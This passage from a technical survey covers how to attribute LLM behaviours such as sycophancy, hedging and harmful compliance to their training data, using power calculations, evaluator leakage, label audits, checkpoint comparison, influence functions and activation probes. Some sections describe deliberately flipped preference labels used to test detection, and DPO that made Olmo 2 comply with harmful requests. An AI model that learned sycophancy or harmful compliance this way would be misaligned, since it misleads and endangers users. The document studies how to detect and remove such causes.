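A 95% interval would extend about 2.3 points on either side of the measured difference. A true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.3 points, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. An experiment of this size would probably detect the 4-point judge effect on prompt set A, but it would probably miss the 1-point effect on B, where the rates are 18% and 17%. Detecting the effect on B would take about 23,000 test prompts per run.

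The two-by-two design helps here because all four runs contribute to the estimate of the average judge effect. With 3,300 test prompts per run and rates near 38%, that effect's standard error is about 0.84 points. The interaction has a standard error of 1.7 points, so an interaction of 3 points could easily go undetected. A nonsignificant interaction in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that the judge matters equally on both sets of prompts.

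Giving every model the same test prompts reduces the uncertainty at no cost, provided the models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Miller's formula for paired results is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.2 points to 0.84. Developers can also sample several answers to each prompt and average the scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness in the models' answers typically contributes more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging it away can reveal differences several times smaller.

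Related test prompts provide less information than independent ones. Blank and colleagues put 1,000 questions to each model and followed each question with 11 different objections from the user, but the 11,000 conversations covered only 1,000 questions. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage became about three times as large after allowing for the shared passages.

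None of these calculations includes variation between training runs. A random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples, and two runs that differ only in the seed can produce models that behave differently. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, the same model trained with the same data and settings complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another, although some of that gap came from randomness in the answers. The Tülu developers saw average benchmark scores from 59.8 to 60.1 across five SFT runs of their 8-billion-parameter model, and from 70.0 to 72.6 across three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model.

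If the true rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of τ points, and the developers train R models per condition, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(1.2² + 2τ²/R)

With τ = 2, the standard error is 3.1 points with one run per condition and 1.7 with five. Even with five runs, the developers would detect a true 4-point effect only about 63% of the time. With one run per condition, the standard error would stay above 2.8 points however many test prompts they used.

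Driss and colleagues used the same seeds for the weighted and unweighted models they compared, which helps if a seed affects both models similarly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had 20 pairs of training runs, one pair for each value. The seed might explain a gap for a single value, but the gap was in the same direction for all 20, which would be very unlikely by chance. Researchers who can't do this many runs sometimes use influence functions, which approximate, without retraining, how removing or reweighting an example would change a model.

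### An evaluator unrelated to the writers and judges

Researchers usually have another model, the evaluator, grade the trained models' answers. If the evaluator also wrote or judged the training data, it may favor models that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers. They then had the three original models compare the students' answers to new questions.

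They measured leakage by how much better each student did with its own teacher as evaluator than with the other student's teacher. For one student, the score is

(win rate from own teacher − average win rate from the two teachers) / average win rate from the two teachers

and the leakage score is the average over both students. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher evaluates them and 40% when the other teacher does, its score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4%, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1%. The pattern was similar with the larger student Qwen 2.5 14B.

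The score near zero could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama were unbiased or that they shared a preference for one student's style, because it only compares the two evaluators with each other.

Li and colleagues also varied how closely the evaluator was related to the writer, using Mistral students and answers that came directly or indirectly from GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation of evaluator to writer | Leakage score |
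|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the evaluator's answers, and now answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer had trained on the evaluator's answers, and now answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Experiments on writers are more exposed to this problem than experiments on judges. When the teachers only labeled preference pairs for DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. When Li and colleagues mixed the teachers' answers with human-written ones or with answers from other models, leakage rose with the teachers' share, and they found no share that was clearly safe. Leakage was also worse on subjective questions than on mathematics. Hedging and flattery are largely matters of wording and tone, so an evaluator's preferences could easily affect how it grades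 them.

The teachers identified their own students' answers with accuracy close to guessing, so asking an evaluator whether it recognizes a text is not a useful check. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. That remedy would be risky in a study of hedging, because the rewriting might remove the hedges too. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges found answers from their own family more predictable, and this familiarity statistically accounted for about 61% of their preference for those answers. The preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, which is large compared with the effects that researchers comparing annotator sources may be trying to detect.

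The evaluator should therefore come from a different model family from every writer and judge in the experiment, as far as the records show. It should also be checked against human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' evaluator agreed with the majority of three human labels on 275 of 299 answers. A comparison of sources needs this check for each condition separately. An evaluator that makes the same mistakes at the same rate in every condition will usually make a real difference look smaller, but one that is more lenient toward models trained on one writer's data can create a difference where none exists. Some behaviors can be measured without an evaluator. For example, Blank and colleagues counted how often a model switched from the correct option to a wrong one on multiple-choice questions.

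### Annotations, instructions and answer pairs in the AIR study

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, set out to separate three parts of a preference dataset: annotations (how a judge scores the answers), instructions (the prompts) and response pairs (the answers chosen for each comparison). They collected answers from 17 open models, had a model score each answer from 0 to 9, and built preference pairs from the scores. To test each part separately, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on 30,000 pairs with ordinary DPO and evaluated it on six benchmarks of general ability.

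One comparison of annotation methods kept the instructions and the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, the same but changed how the judge was asked for scores. DPO raised the average benchmark score from 34.0 to 43.5 when the judge scored each answer separately with no guidelines, to 41.5 when it scored two answers side by side, and to 40.3 when it also had to work through a detailed checklist. The number of pairs was the same in each case, but the scores determined which answers formed a pair, so the candidate answers in the training set could differ.

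That 3-point spread came from a single judge. The Tülu developers varied the judge instead, having five models judge the same 10,000 prompts and answers. After DPO, the trained models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. The two experiments used different benchmarks, so their scales are not directly comparable, but they suggest that how developers question a model judge can matter more than which capable model they choose. A human judge and a model judge could also differ because they were given different instructions.

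He and colleagues kept the instructions on which different models' answers received similar scores. These worked better than instructions with widely varying scores, and 2.2 points better than instructions that two models had rated as high-quality. However, the filter depends on the judge's scores and on the models that wrote the answers. A different judge would select different prompts, so the test does not isolate the effect of the prompts from that of the judge and the answering models.

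The average on three of the benchmarks depended heavily on which models wrote the answers in each pair. It was 29.4 when both preferred and rejected answers could come from either the model in training or other models. It fell to 23.4 when the model in training wrote all the preferred answers and other models wrote all the rejected ones, and to 15.9 when these roles were reversed. He and colleagues suspect that when the label always matches the writer, the model learns superficial differences between the writers. A dataset in which people wrote every preferred answer and a model wrote every rejected one would carry the same risk, and the effects of learning those differences would be easy to mistake for the effects of human judgment.

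Finally, they combined their best choices one at a time in datasets of 14,000 pairs:

| Training data | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs | 40.37 | |
| Each answer scored separately | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| Improved answer pairs | 44.61 | +2.46 |
| Filtered instructions | 45.68 | +1.07 |

He and colleagues take the total gain of 5.31 points as confirmation that each part contributes independently. But gains measured one after another always add up to the total, whatever the order, as 4 + 9 and 12 + 1 both added up to 13 in the invented example. Filtering the instructions first might have produced a larger or smaller gain than 1.07 points. The tables also give only one figure per condition, with no range across training seeds, and the smallest gain is less than the spread between seeds in the larger Tülu model.

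All the judges in these experiments were models, and the benchmarks measured general ability, not factual errors, hedging, sycophancy or refusals. Testing human judges in the same framework would require people to score the same answers under the same instructions. To find out whether the gains from the three improvements add together, He and colleagues would need eight datasets, one for every combination of the old and new annotations, instructions and answer pairs.

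## Estimating source effects without retraining

A two-by-two comparison with five seeds per condition requires 20 training runs and new labels. Before paying for that, developers can audit the labels they already have, compare the checkpoints saved after each training stage, or calculate influence functions. These methods are listed roughly from least to most expensive, and all of them can miss a real effect or suggest a false one.

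### Auditing the labels

An audit measures whether judges tended to choose answers with a particular trait, such as agreement with the user. A grader, usually a model, compares the two answers in each pair and decides which has more of the trait, or whether they are equal. The result is a gap:

gap = P(chosen has more) − P(chosen has less)

If the chosen answer is more agreeable than the rejected one in 35% of pairs, less agreeable in 25%, and equally agreeable in the rest, the gap is 10 percentage points. Its standard error is √((0.35 + 0.25 − 0.10²)/n), or 2.4 points for 1,000 pairs and 0.8 points for 10,000.

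The size of the gap depends on the candidate answers as well as the judge. If the answers differ in the trait in a share d of pairs, and the judge picks the one with more of it in a share q of those, then

gap = d · (2q − 1)

In the example, d is 60% and q is about 58%. The same judge would produce a gap of only 1.7 points in a dataset where 10% of the pairs differed in agreeableness. A small gap can therefore come from an impartial judge or from similar candidates, so an audit should report d and q separately. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. It looks for traits with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This can reveal traits that nobody thought to look for. *Automated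 Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* applies the same technique to the choices of model judges.

Overall gaps can also mislead when two datasets contain different prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slightly larger overall gap for agreeableness in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, but on high-stakes prompts the gap was 2.9% in HH-RLHF and 16.3% in Chatbot Arena. To correct for different proportions of each type of prompt, one can calculate the gap within slices of similar prompts, such as those in which the user states a false medical belief, and then average these gaps with the same weights for both datasets. The datasets may still differ in their candidate answers and in the prompts within each slice.

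Both problems disappear if two judges label the same pairs, which amounts to a small relabeling experiment without the training run. Suppose a person and a model judge 2,000 pairs in which the user is mistaken and one answer agrees with the user more than the other does. They disagree on 400 pairs. The person picked the more agreeable answer in 240 of these, and the model did in the other 160. The difference between their gaps is 2 × (240 − 160)/2,000, or 8 points, with a standard error of about 2 points.

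A trained model may not learn the preference that an audit of its training data measures. If the more agreeable answers are also longer, the model may learn to write longer answers instead. It can also learn a habit that the audit would miss, as happened with the Qwen pairs that Blank and colleagues studied.

### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in its training. If developers release one after each stage, anyone can give all of them the same test prompts and subtract:

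change during a stage = rate after the stage − rate before it

Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo models, publishes intermediate checkpoints along with its preference data and training recipes. Researchers can use these to find the training stage in which a behavior changed and examine the data from that stage.

Yang and colleagues found that Olmo 3's score on one measure of sycophancy rose by 8.0 points during SFT, 2.2 during DPO and 11.7 during the reinforcement learning that followed. Relabeling the DPO pairs would be a poor first step in investigating the last increase, because it happened after training on those pairs had ended. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can hide changes in opposite directions. For example, Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that Olmo 3 gave more weight to safety-related values after SFT and less after DPO.

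Comparing checkpoints can't identify which writer or judge caused a behavior, because each stage changes several things at once. DPO, for example, introduces prompts, candidate answers, labels and a different training method. A small change during DPO could be the net result of two larger, opposing changes, if the candidate answers increased sycophancy and the judge's choices reduced it. A habit may also appear at a later stage than the one that produced it, since later training can bring out a tendency the model acquired earlier.

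### Influence functions for a reward model

An influence function estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight, and for a reward model that example is a preference pair. Let m be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss on a pair d is

ℓ(d) = log(1 + exp(−m))

The loss is small when the model gives the chosen answer a much higher score. The calculation then has four steps:

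1. Choose a validation set, which is a small set of pairs with trusted labels that test for the behavior in question. Let L be the average loss on these pairs. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how fast L would rise with each of the model's parameters.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on one training pair, ∇ℓ(d). Training on the pair pushes the parameters in the opposite direction.
3. Multiply ∇ℓ(d) by the inverse of the Hessian, H. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves around the trained parameters. The same push moves the parameters a long way where the curve is shallow and a short way where it is steep.
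4. Combine the results:

influence(d) = −∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

A positive influence means that more weight on the pair would make the validation loss worse. Each of n training pairs has a weight of 1/n, so the estimate for removing a whole source S is

predicted change in L = −(1/n) × (sum of influence(d) over all pairs in S)

As an example, a hypothetical reward model has one parameter, θ, which it adds to the score of any answer that agrees with the user. Each of its 10,000 training pairs contains one agreeing and one correcting answer, and the judges chose agreement in exactly half of them, so training sets θ to 0. In the validation pairs, the correcting answer is always better. Raising θ would increase the validation loss at a rate of 0.5 and reduce the loss at the same rate on each training pair where the judges chose agreement. The Hessian is 0.25, so each of those training pairs has an influence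 of −0.5 × (1/0.25) × (−0.5) = 1. If one group of contractors supplied 2,000 of them, removing the group is predicted to lower the validation loss by (2,000/10,000) × 1 = 0.2.

This is an estimate for removal, with its usual drawback that the prompts go along with the labels. When a second judge has labeled the same pairs, the same method can estimate the effect of relabeling. Reversing a label changes the loss on a pair from log(1 + exp(−m)) to log(1 + exp(m)), and the difference is exactly m. The estimate is therefore

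predicted change in L = −(1/n) × (sum of ∇L · H⁻¹ ∇m over the pairs on which the judges disagree)

Both formulas also work for DPO, with its log-probability ratios in place of reward scores.

For a large model, the Hessian is far too big to calculate. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an approximation that needs only products between gradients. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B with LoRA, which left 42 million parameters to consider, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence scores then took 92 seconds. A new validation set for another behavior would add little computing time.

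### Finding biased labels in HH-RLHF

Min and colleagues tested whether influence could find labels that they had deliberately biased. For each of two tests, they took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and reversed some of the labels without changing the prompts or answers. In the length test, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer answer. In the sycophancy test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer's sycophancy from 1 to 5, and the researchers reversed 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic answer. The validation set for the length test contained 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, and the set for the sycophancy test contained 171 pairs in which they had preferred the less sycophantic one.

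The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair ranks above a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. Influence scored 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best of the other ranking methods, which used the reward model's confidence in each label, scored 0.616 and 0.585. At the same rate of false alarms, influence also found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy. This comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose the more helpful answer, not to look for either bias.

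With an AUC of 0.711, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the reversed sycophancy labels also flagged 51% of the other pairs. In a set of 15,000 pairs, only about 500 of the roughly 7,800 flagged had reversed labels. The original crowdworkers may have mislabeled some of the others. To check, the researchers calculated influence on the unaltered data and had four people, two of them from the research team, judge the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with 47 labels in the length test, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33.

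The results depended heavily on the validation set. When people had preferred the longer answer in the validation pairs, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.202, because the method ranked the biased labels as the most helpful. With short preferred answers from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was 0.620. About 50 validation pairs were enough to detect either bias.

Min and colleagues then reversed the 6.26% of labels ranked most harmful by influence in the sycophancy test and retrained the reward model. On the 171 validation pairs where the less sycophantic answer was better, its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9%, above the 62.6% it achieved with the original human labels. Accuracy fell from 74% to 68% on pairs where the more sycophantic answer was better. They used the same 171 pairs to choose which labels to reverse and to measure the improvement, so the gain on new pairs might be smaller.

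In another experiment, the researchers tried to use influence estimates to guide a judge. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a novice, Bob, who both judged answers by a weighted sum of scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gave most weight to correctness and counted verbosity against an answer, while the five versions of Bob used other weights. Alice labeled 432 pairs and Bob labeled 8,218. Using Alice's pairs as the validation set, the researchers split Bob's pairs by influence into a more helpful half and a less helpful half, then fitted new weights for him that separated the two. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of his reward model rose by 2.2 points. Real judges may not follow advice as exactly as the simulated Bob did, and they may disagree about how correct an answer is as well as how much correctness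 matters.

None of these experiments compared human judges with model judges. They show that influence estimates can find labels with a known bias, which would be useful for checking either kind of judge.

### Why a sum can misstate a source's effect

Influence describes the effect of a tiny change in weight, but removing a source is a large change, so the estimate can be too small or too large. In the one-parameter example, the predicted change in validation loss is −0.2 both for removing 2,000 pairs that favor agreement and for reversing the labels on 1,000 such pairs. The actual changes would be −0.223 for removal and −0.182 for reversal.

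Redundant training data can cause bigger errors. Once a reward model has learned from thousands of similar pairs that judges like flattery, it predicts each label easily, and the gradient for each pair is close to zero. The pairs' influences then add up to a small total, even though removing all the pairs might eliminate the preference for flattery. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness, cautioning that influence scores do not predict how large the effect of retraining will be. The paper used influence functions to study how a small language model learns grammar, and checked the method by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed.

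Influence estimates may be more reliable for ranking sources than for measuring the size of their effects. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of up to a quarter of the training data from simple classifiers and retrained them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 or higher, though the predictions were usually too small. For groups made up of one crowdworker's examples, in a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. One worker had written 35,000 examples, and retraining without them reduced overall performance, as influence had predicted. That comparison removed each worker's prompts along with their writing, so it could not separate their effects. The models were also much simpler than a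 neural reward model, and Koh and colleagues showed mathematically that predicted and actual effects do not always agree this closely.

Later experiments were less encouraging. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, chose groups of similar examples and found that the correlation ranged from strong to nearly zero across six combinations of dataset and model. Adding a term for each pair of examples in a group, which measures whether the two would shift the model in similar ways, raised the correlation by up to 0.67. They also used influence to choose 5% of a pool of 270,000 demonstrations for training Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average benchmark score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for a random selection and 66.9 for a selection made with the extra term.

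A sum can also be close to zero because large effects cancel, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One*. If half of a company's contractors reward flattery and the other half penalize it, the company's total influence on sycophancy may be negligible, even though replacing either half would matter. Choi, Heo and colleagues also found that estimates tended to be less accurate for groups whose members' effects varied more. Developers should therefore report the positive and negative contributions separately, and calculate a total for each contractor or model as well as for each source.

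### A probe checked by retraining

Researchers often test attribution methods on bad examples they planted, because nobody knows the correct answer for ordinary training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which traces unwanted behavior through gradients, takes this approach. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, instead examines a behavior that arose without planted examples. Olmo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT but often complied after DPO if the user added a formatting instruction. For example, when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, the SFT model never complied, while the DPO model did so 95% of the time.

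The researchers built a probe, a direction in the network's activations (the internal values it computes while processing text) that corresponds to a behavior. They used 150 requests that the DPO model complied with and the SFT model refused. For each request, they ran both answers through the SFT model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's. The probe was the mean of the 150 differences. For each of the 378,000 DPO pairs, they then subtracted the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed in the probe's direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

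Goodfire then repeated the DPO training with altered data:

| Change to the DPO data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 writers | 84% |

The probe worked better than both a gradient-based method and a model that rated the answers' toxicity when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but worse than both when they removed only a few. Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the toxicity ratings.

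Swapping the labels kept the prompts and answers the same, so the choice of preferred answer clearly contributed to the behavior. GPT-4o made that choice by scoring answers from 20 models with a rubric. It is unclear whether human judges would have chosen differently, because the researchers reversed labels selected for their link to the behavior. The result for the four writers is harder to interpret, because removing their pairs also removed prompts and GPT-4o's labels, and each ranking method selected a different four. The 84% came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 requests individually. One such ranking is weak evidence for blaming particular writers.

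Similar methods can predict changes before any training. Sun and colleagues predicted how the model's values would change by comparing the activation differences in Olmo 3's DPO pairs with directions for particular values. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. Goodfire found that DPO on the preference data for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 made models less robust to some harmful requests. Neither result separates the judge's contribution from that of the prompts and candidate answers.

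### When to pay for a relabeling run

A relabeling run is worth doing when the two judges lean in different directions on the relevant prompts and the behavior changed noticeably in the stage that used their labels. To test the first condition, developers can have the second judge label a random sample of the existing pairs for those prompts. A reasonable threshold is that the difference between the judges' gaps be at least twice its standard error. The earlier example, a difference of 8 points with a standard error of 2, easily passes.

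For the second condition, the change between checkpoints should be at least as large as the smallest effect the planned runs could reliably detect, which is about 5 points with five runs per condition and the seed variation assumed earlier. If DPO changed the behavior by only 2 points, it would usually be better to study the SFT data first. The exception is when the influence estimate for relabeling is large and has the same direction as the audit result, because the judge's effect may then have offset an opposite effect of the prompts or candidate answers. The size of the influence estimate is too unreliable for the estimate to justify a run by itself.

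If a behavior increased sharply during preference training but the judges barely differ, new labels are unlikely to change much. The candidate answers are then a more likely cause, so the developers should keep the prompts and have different writers answer them.

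## Replacing human demonstrations with model-written answers: accuracy and factual errors

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared training on human-written and model-written answers to the same questions. They took five public datasets in which people had written out the reasoning behind each answer, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 answer the questions too. They then fine-tuned two small chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on each set of answers. Three of the datasets supplied 1,000 training questions each, and the two programming datasets supplied fewer.

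The table shows the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH has competition problems, ECQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and MBPP has short Python exercises.

| Questions | Model in training | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
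| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| MATH (algebra) | Mistral | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| MATH (algebra) | Llama 2 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA | Mistral | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| ECQA | Llama 2 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| MBPP | Mistral | | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| MBPP | Llama 2 | | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |

Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2 points after training on the human answers and by 18 after training on GPT-4's. The advantage of model-written answers was less clear for Llama 2. Its 2.4-point gap on algebra was slightly larger than the standard error (about 1.8 points with 752 test questions), and its gap on MBPP was negligible. On HumanEval, the other programming dataset, Llama 2 solved 24 of 164 problems after training on human answers, 26 after GPT-4's and 23 after Claude's.

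The choice of writer also affected skills that the training questions did not cover. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.0% to 13.2% after training on the human answers to ECQA, but rose to 37.9% after training on GPT-4's answers to the same questions. Human answers sometimes led to higher GSM8K accuracy, though. When Llama 2 trained on algebra, its accuracy was 36.0% with human answers, 35.0% with GPT-4's and 31.7% with Claude's.

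The questions were the same for every writer, so they cannot explain these gaps, but the answers differed in several ways. GPT-4's algebra answers were about twice as long as the human ones. GPT-4 saw the correct option before writing each ECQA explanation, but it did not see the correct answers to the math problems and got some of them wrong. In a later test, the same version of GPT-4 solved only 82.5% of 1,000 algebra problems. Mistral therefore learned more algebra from answers that were less accurate than the human ones.

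### Familiarity and added detail

Ren and colleagues proposed that a model learns better from text that resembles what it would write itself. They call this familiarity and measure it by perplexity before training:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token t | question, earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, and P is the probability the model gives to each one. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 4 if the probability is one quarter. Mistral and Llama 2 assigned lower perplexity to answers from GPT-4, Claude and each other than to the human answers.

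Spelling out more steps does not seem to fully explain why training on model-written answers gives higher accuracy than training on human ones. To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4 write longer answers, some in its own style and some by expanding the human solutions. Mistral's algebra accuracy was 30.2% after training on GPT-4's ordinary answers (329 tokens on average), 23.9% with step-by-step answers (452 tokens) and 22.3% with expanded human solutions (484 tokens). Detail did help in some cases, such as GSM8K, where expanding the human solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 43.4% to 50.6%. Even there, GPT-4's ordinary answers gave 59.7% and were much shorter.

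A second test changed only the wording. GPT-4 and Claude paraphrased their own answers, and the researchers sorted the versions into a low-perplexity set and a high-perplexity set. Training on the low-perplexity set gave better results in all 12 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on GPT-4's answers with a perplexity of 2.1, and 23.1% after training on those with a perplexity of 4.7. This is good evidence that wording matters, provided the paraphrases did not introduce mistakes. Wording may not be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral scored 54.7% on GSM8K even with the high-perplexity versions of GPT-4's answers, well above the 43.4% it scored with human answers.

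Model-written answers can also improve accuracy when the writer is not a stronger model. Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style, and the researchers kept the rewrites with correct final answers. On GSM8K, 73.7% of the rewrites passed, and training on those gave 51.0% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for the full set of human solutions. Only 24% of the algebra rewrites passed, so the researchers compared them with the human solutions to the same 240 problems. Training on the rewrites gave 19.6% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for the human solutions. Without this matching, the two training sets would have differed in their prompts as well as their writer, because rewrites of easier problems were probably more likely to pass the filter.

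In another variant, Mistral answered the questions itself and GPT-4 corrected the errors with as few changes as possible. These answers were shorter than GPT-4's own and had a lower perplexity (2.5 against 3.8). Training on them gave slightly better results on algebra (31.4%) and slightly worse results on GSM8K (56.2%).

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write deliberately redundant answers to ECQA. Mistral gave them a lower perplexity than GPT-4o's ordinary answers, although it would hardly ever write that way itself. They proposed self-aligned perplexity instead, which takes three steps:

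1. The model in training answers a different question.
2. That answer goes into the prompt as an example of style to follow.
3. The researchers calculate the perplexity of the candidate answer given this prompt.

Self-aligned perplexity gives a worse score to a fluent answer in an unusual style than ordinary perplexity does. On GSM8K, for example, Mistral reached 62.7% accuracy after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on Claude's ordinary answers. Ordinary perplexity favored Claude's answers (1.96 against 2.09, where lower is better), while self-aligned perplexity favored the step-by-step ones (2.26 against 2.45).

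The practical gain was modest. The researchers used 50 examples to choose among several models and prompting methods for each task. The chosen answers led to an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average method and about 63.5% for always using Claude. Self-aligned perplexity is an easy way to discard unpromising writers, but a difference this small is not enough to tell whether one writer is better than another.

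### Newer models and current recipes

Ren, Chen and Liu also repeated the comparison of human and model writers on newer models, with three random seeds per condition. Each cell gives the accuracy after training on 1,000 human answers, or fewer for MBPP, followed by the accuracy after training on GPT-4o's answers:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.2 / 62.0 | 67.8 / 81.6 | 89.9 / 89.7 |
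| MATH (algebra) | 19.4 / 32.4 | 40.4 / 55.9 | 89.4 / 91.6 |
| ECQA | 68.4 / 70.3 | 70.1 / 74.0 | 79.3 / 79.4 |
| MBPP | 32.5 / 36.2 | 44.5 / 48.2 | 59.0 / 59.1 |

The 2024 result held for Mistral and Llama 3 but nearly disappeared for Qwen2.5, most likely because Qwen2.5 had little left to learn from these questions. Across tasks and models, the source of the answers hardly mattered when training on 1,000 examples gave almost the same accuracy as training on 100. On tasks where Qwen2.5 could still improve, such as a test of using software tools, its accuracy varied by more than 11 points depending on which model and prompt produced the answers.

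All the human answers in the table include reasoning. Some other datasets contain only bare correct answers, and training on these gave mixed results. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, Mistral scored 77.2% after training on bare answers and 65.9% after training on GPT-4o's explanations. But bare answers can damage other skills. After training on bare answers to reading-comprehension questions, Mistral solved only 8.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 51.2% after training on GPT-4o's explanations for the same questions. Human labels without reasoning differ from model-written explanations in format as well as in who wrote them.

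In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models instead of chat models, using Gemma 2 27B to write the model answers. On MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B reached 40% accuracy when trained on human answers and 49% when trained on Gemma's correct answers. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figures were 28% and 47%. The 7B chat model in the Qwen2.5 family showed no gap on the same dataset, so whether the writer appears to matter can depend on the model's size or on whether it is already a chat model. Qwen2.5 1.5B was already strong on math and gained little there from any fine-tuning.

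When Gemma paraphrased the human MATH solutions without adding detail, accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma 2 2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma 2 9B. The paraphrases lowered perplexity from 4.00 to 3.87. That seems a small change to produce a 7-point gain, so the paraphrases may have helped in some other way too. Chandra and colleagues report the highest test accuracy each model reached during training, so every figure is somewhat inflated.

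Current recipes often train on much longer reasoning, in which a model tries several approaches and checks its own work. According to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 20 examples from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview were enough to teach the pretrained Qwen2.5 32B to reason this way. Human-written reasoning was less effective, even after several rounds of editing, and so was reasoning from ordinary chat models. This suggests that the writer's experience with long reasoning mattered more than whether the writer was a human or a model.

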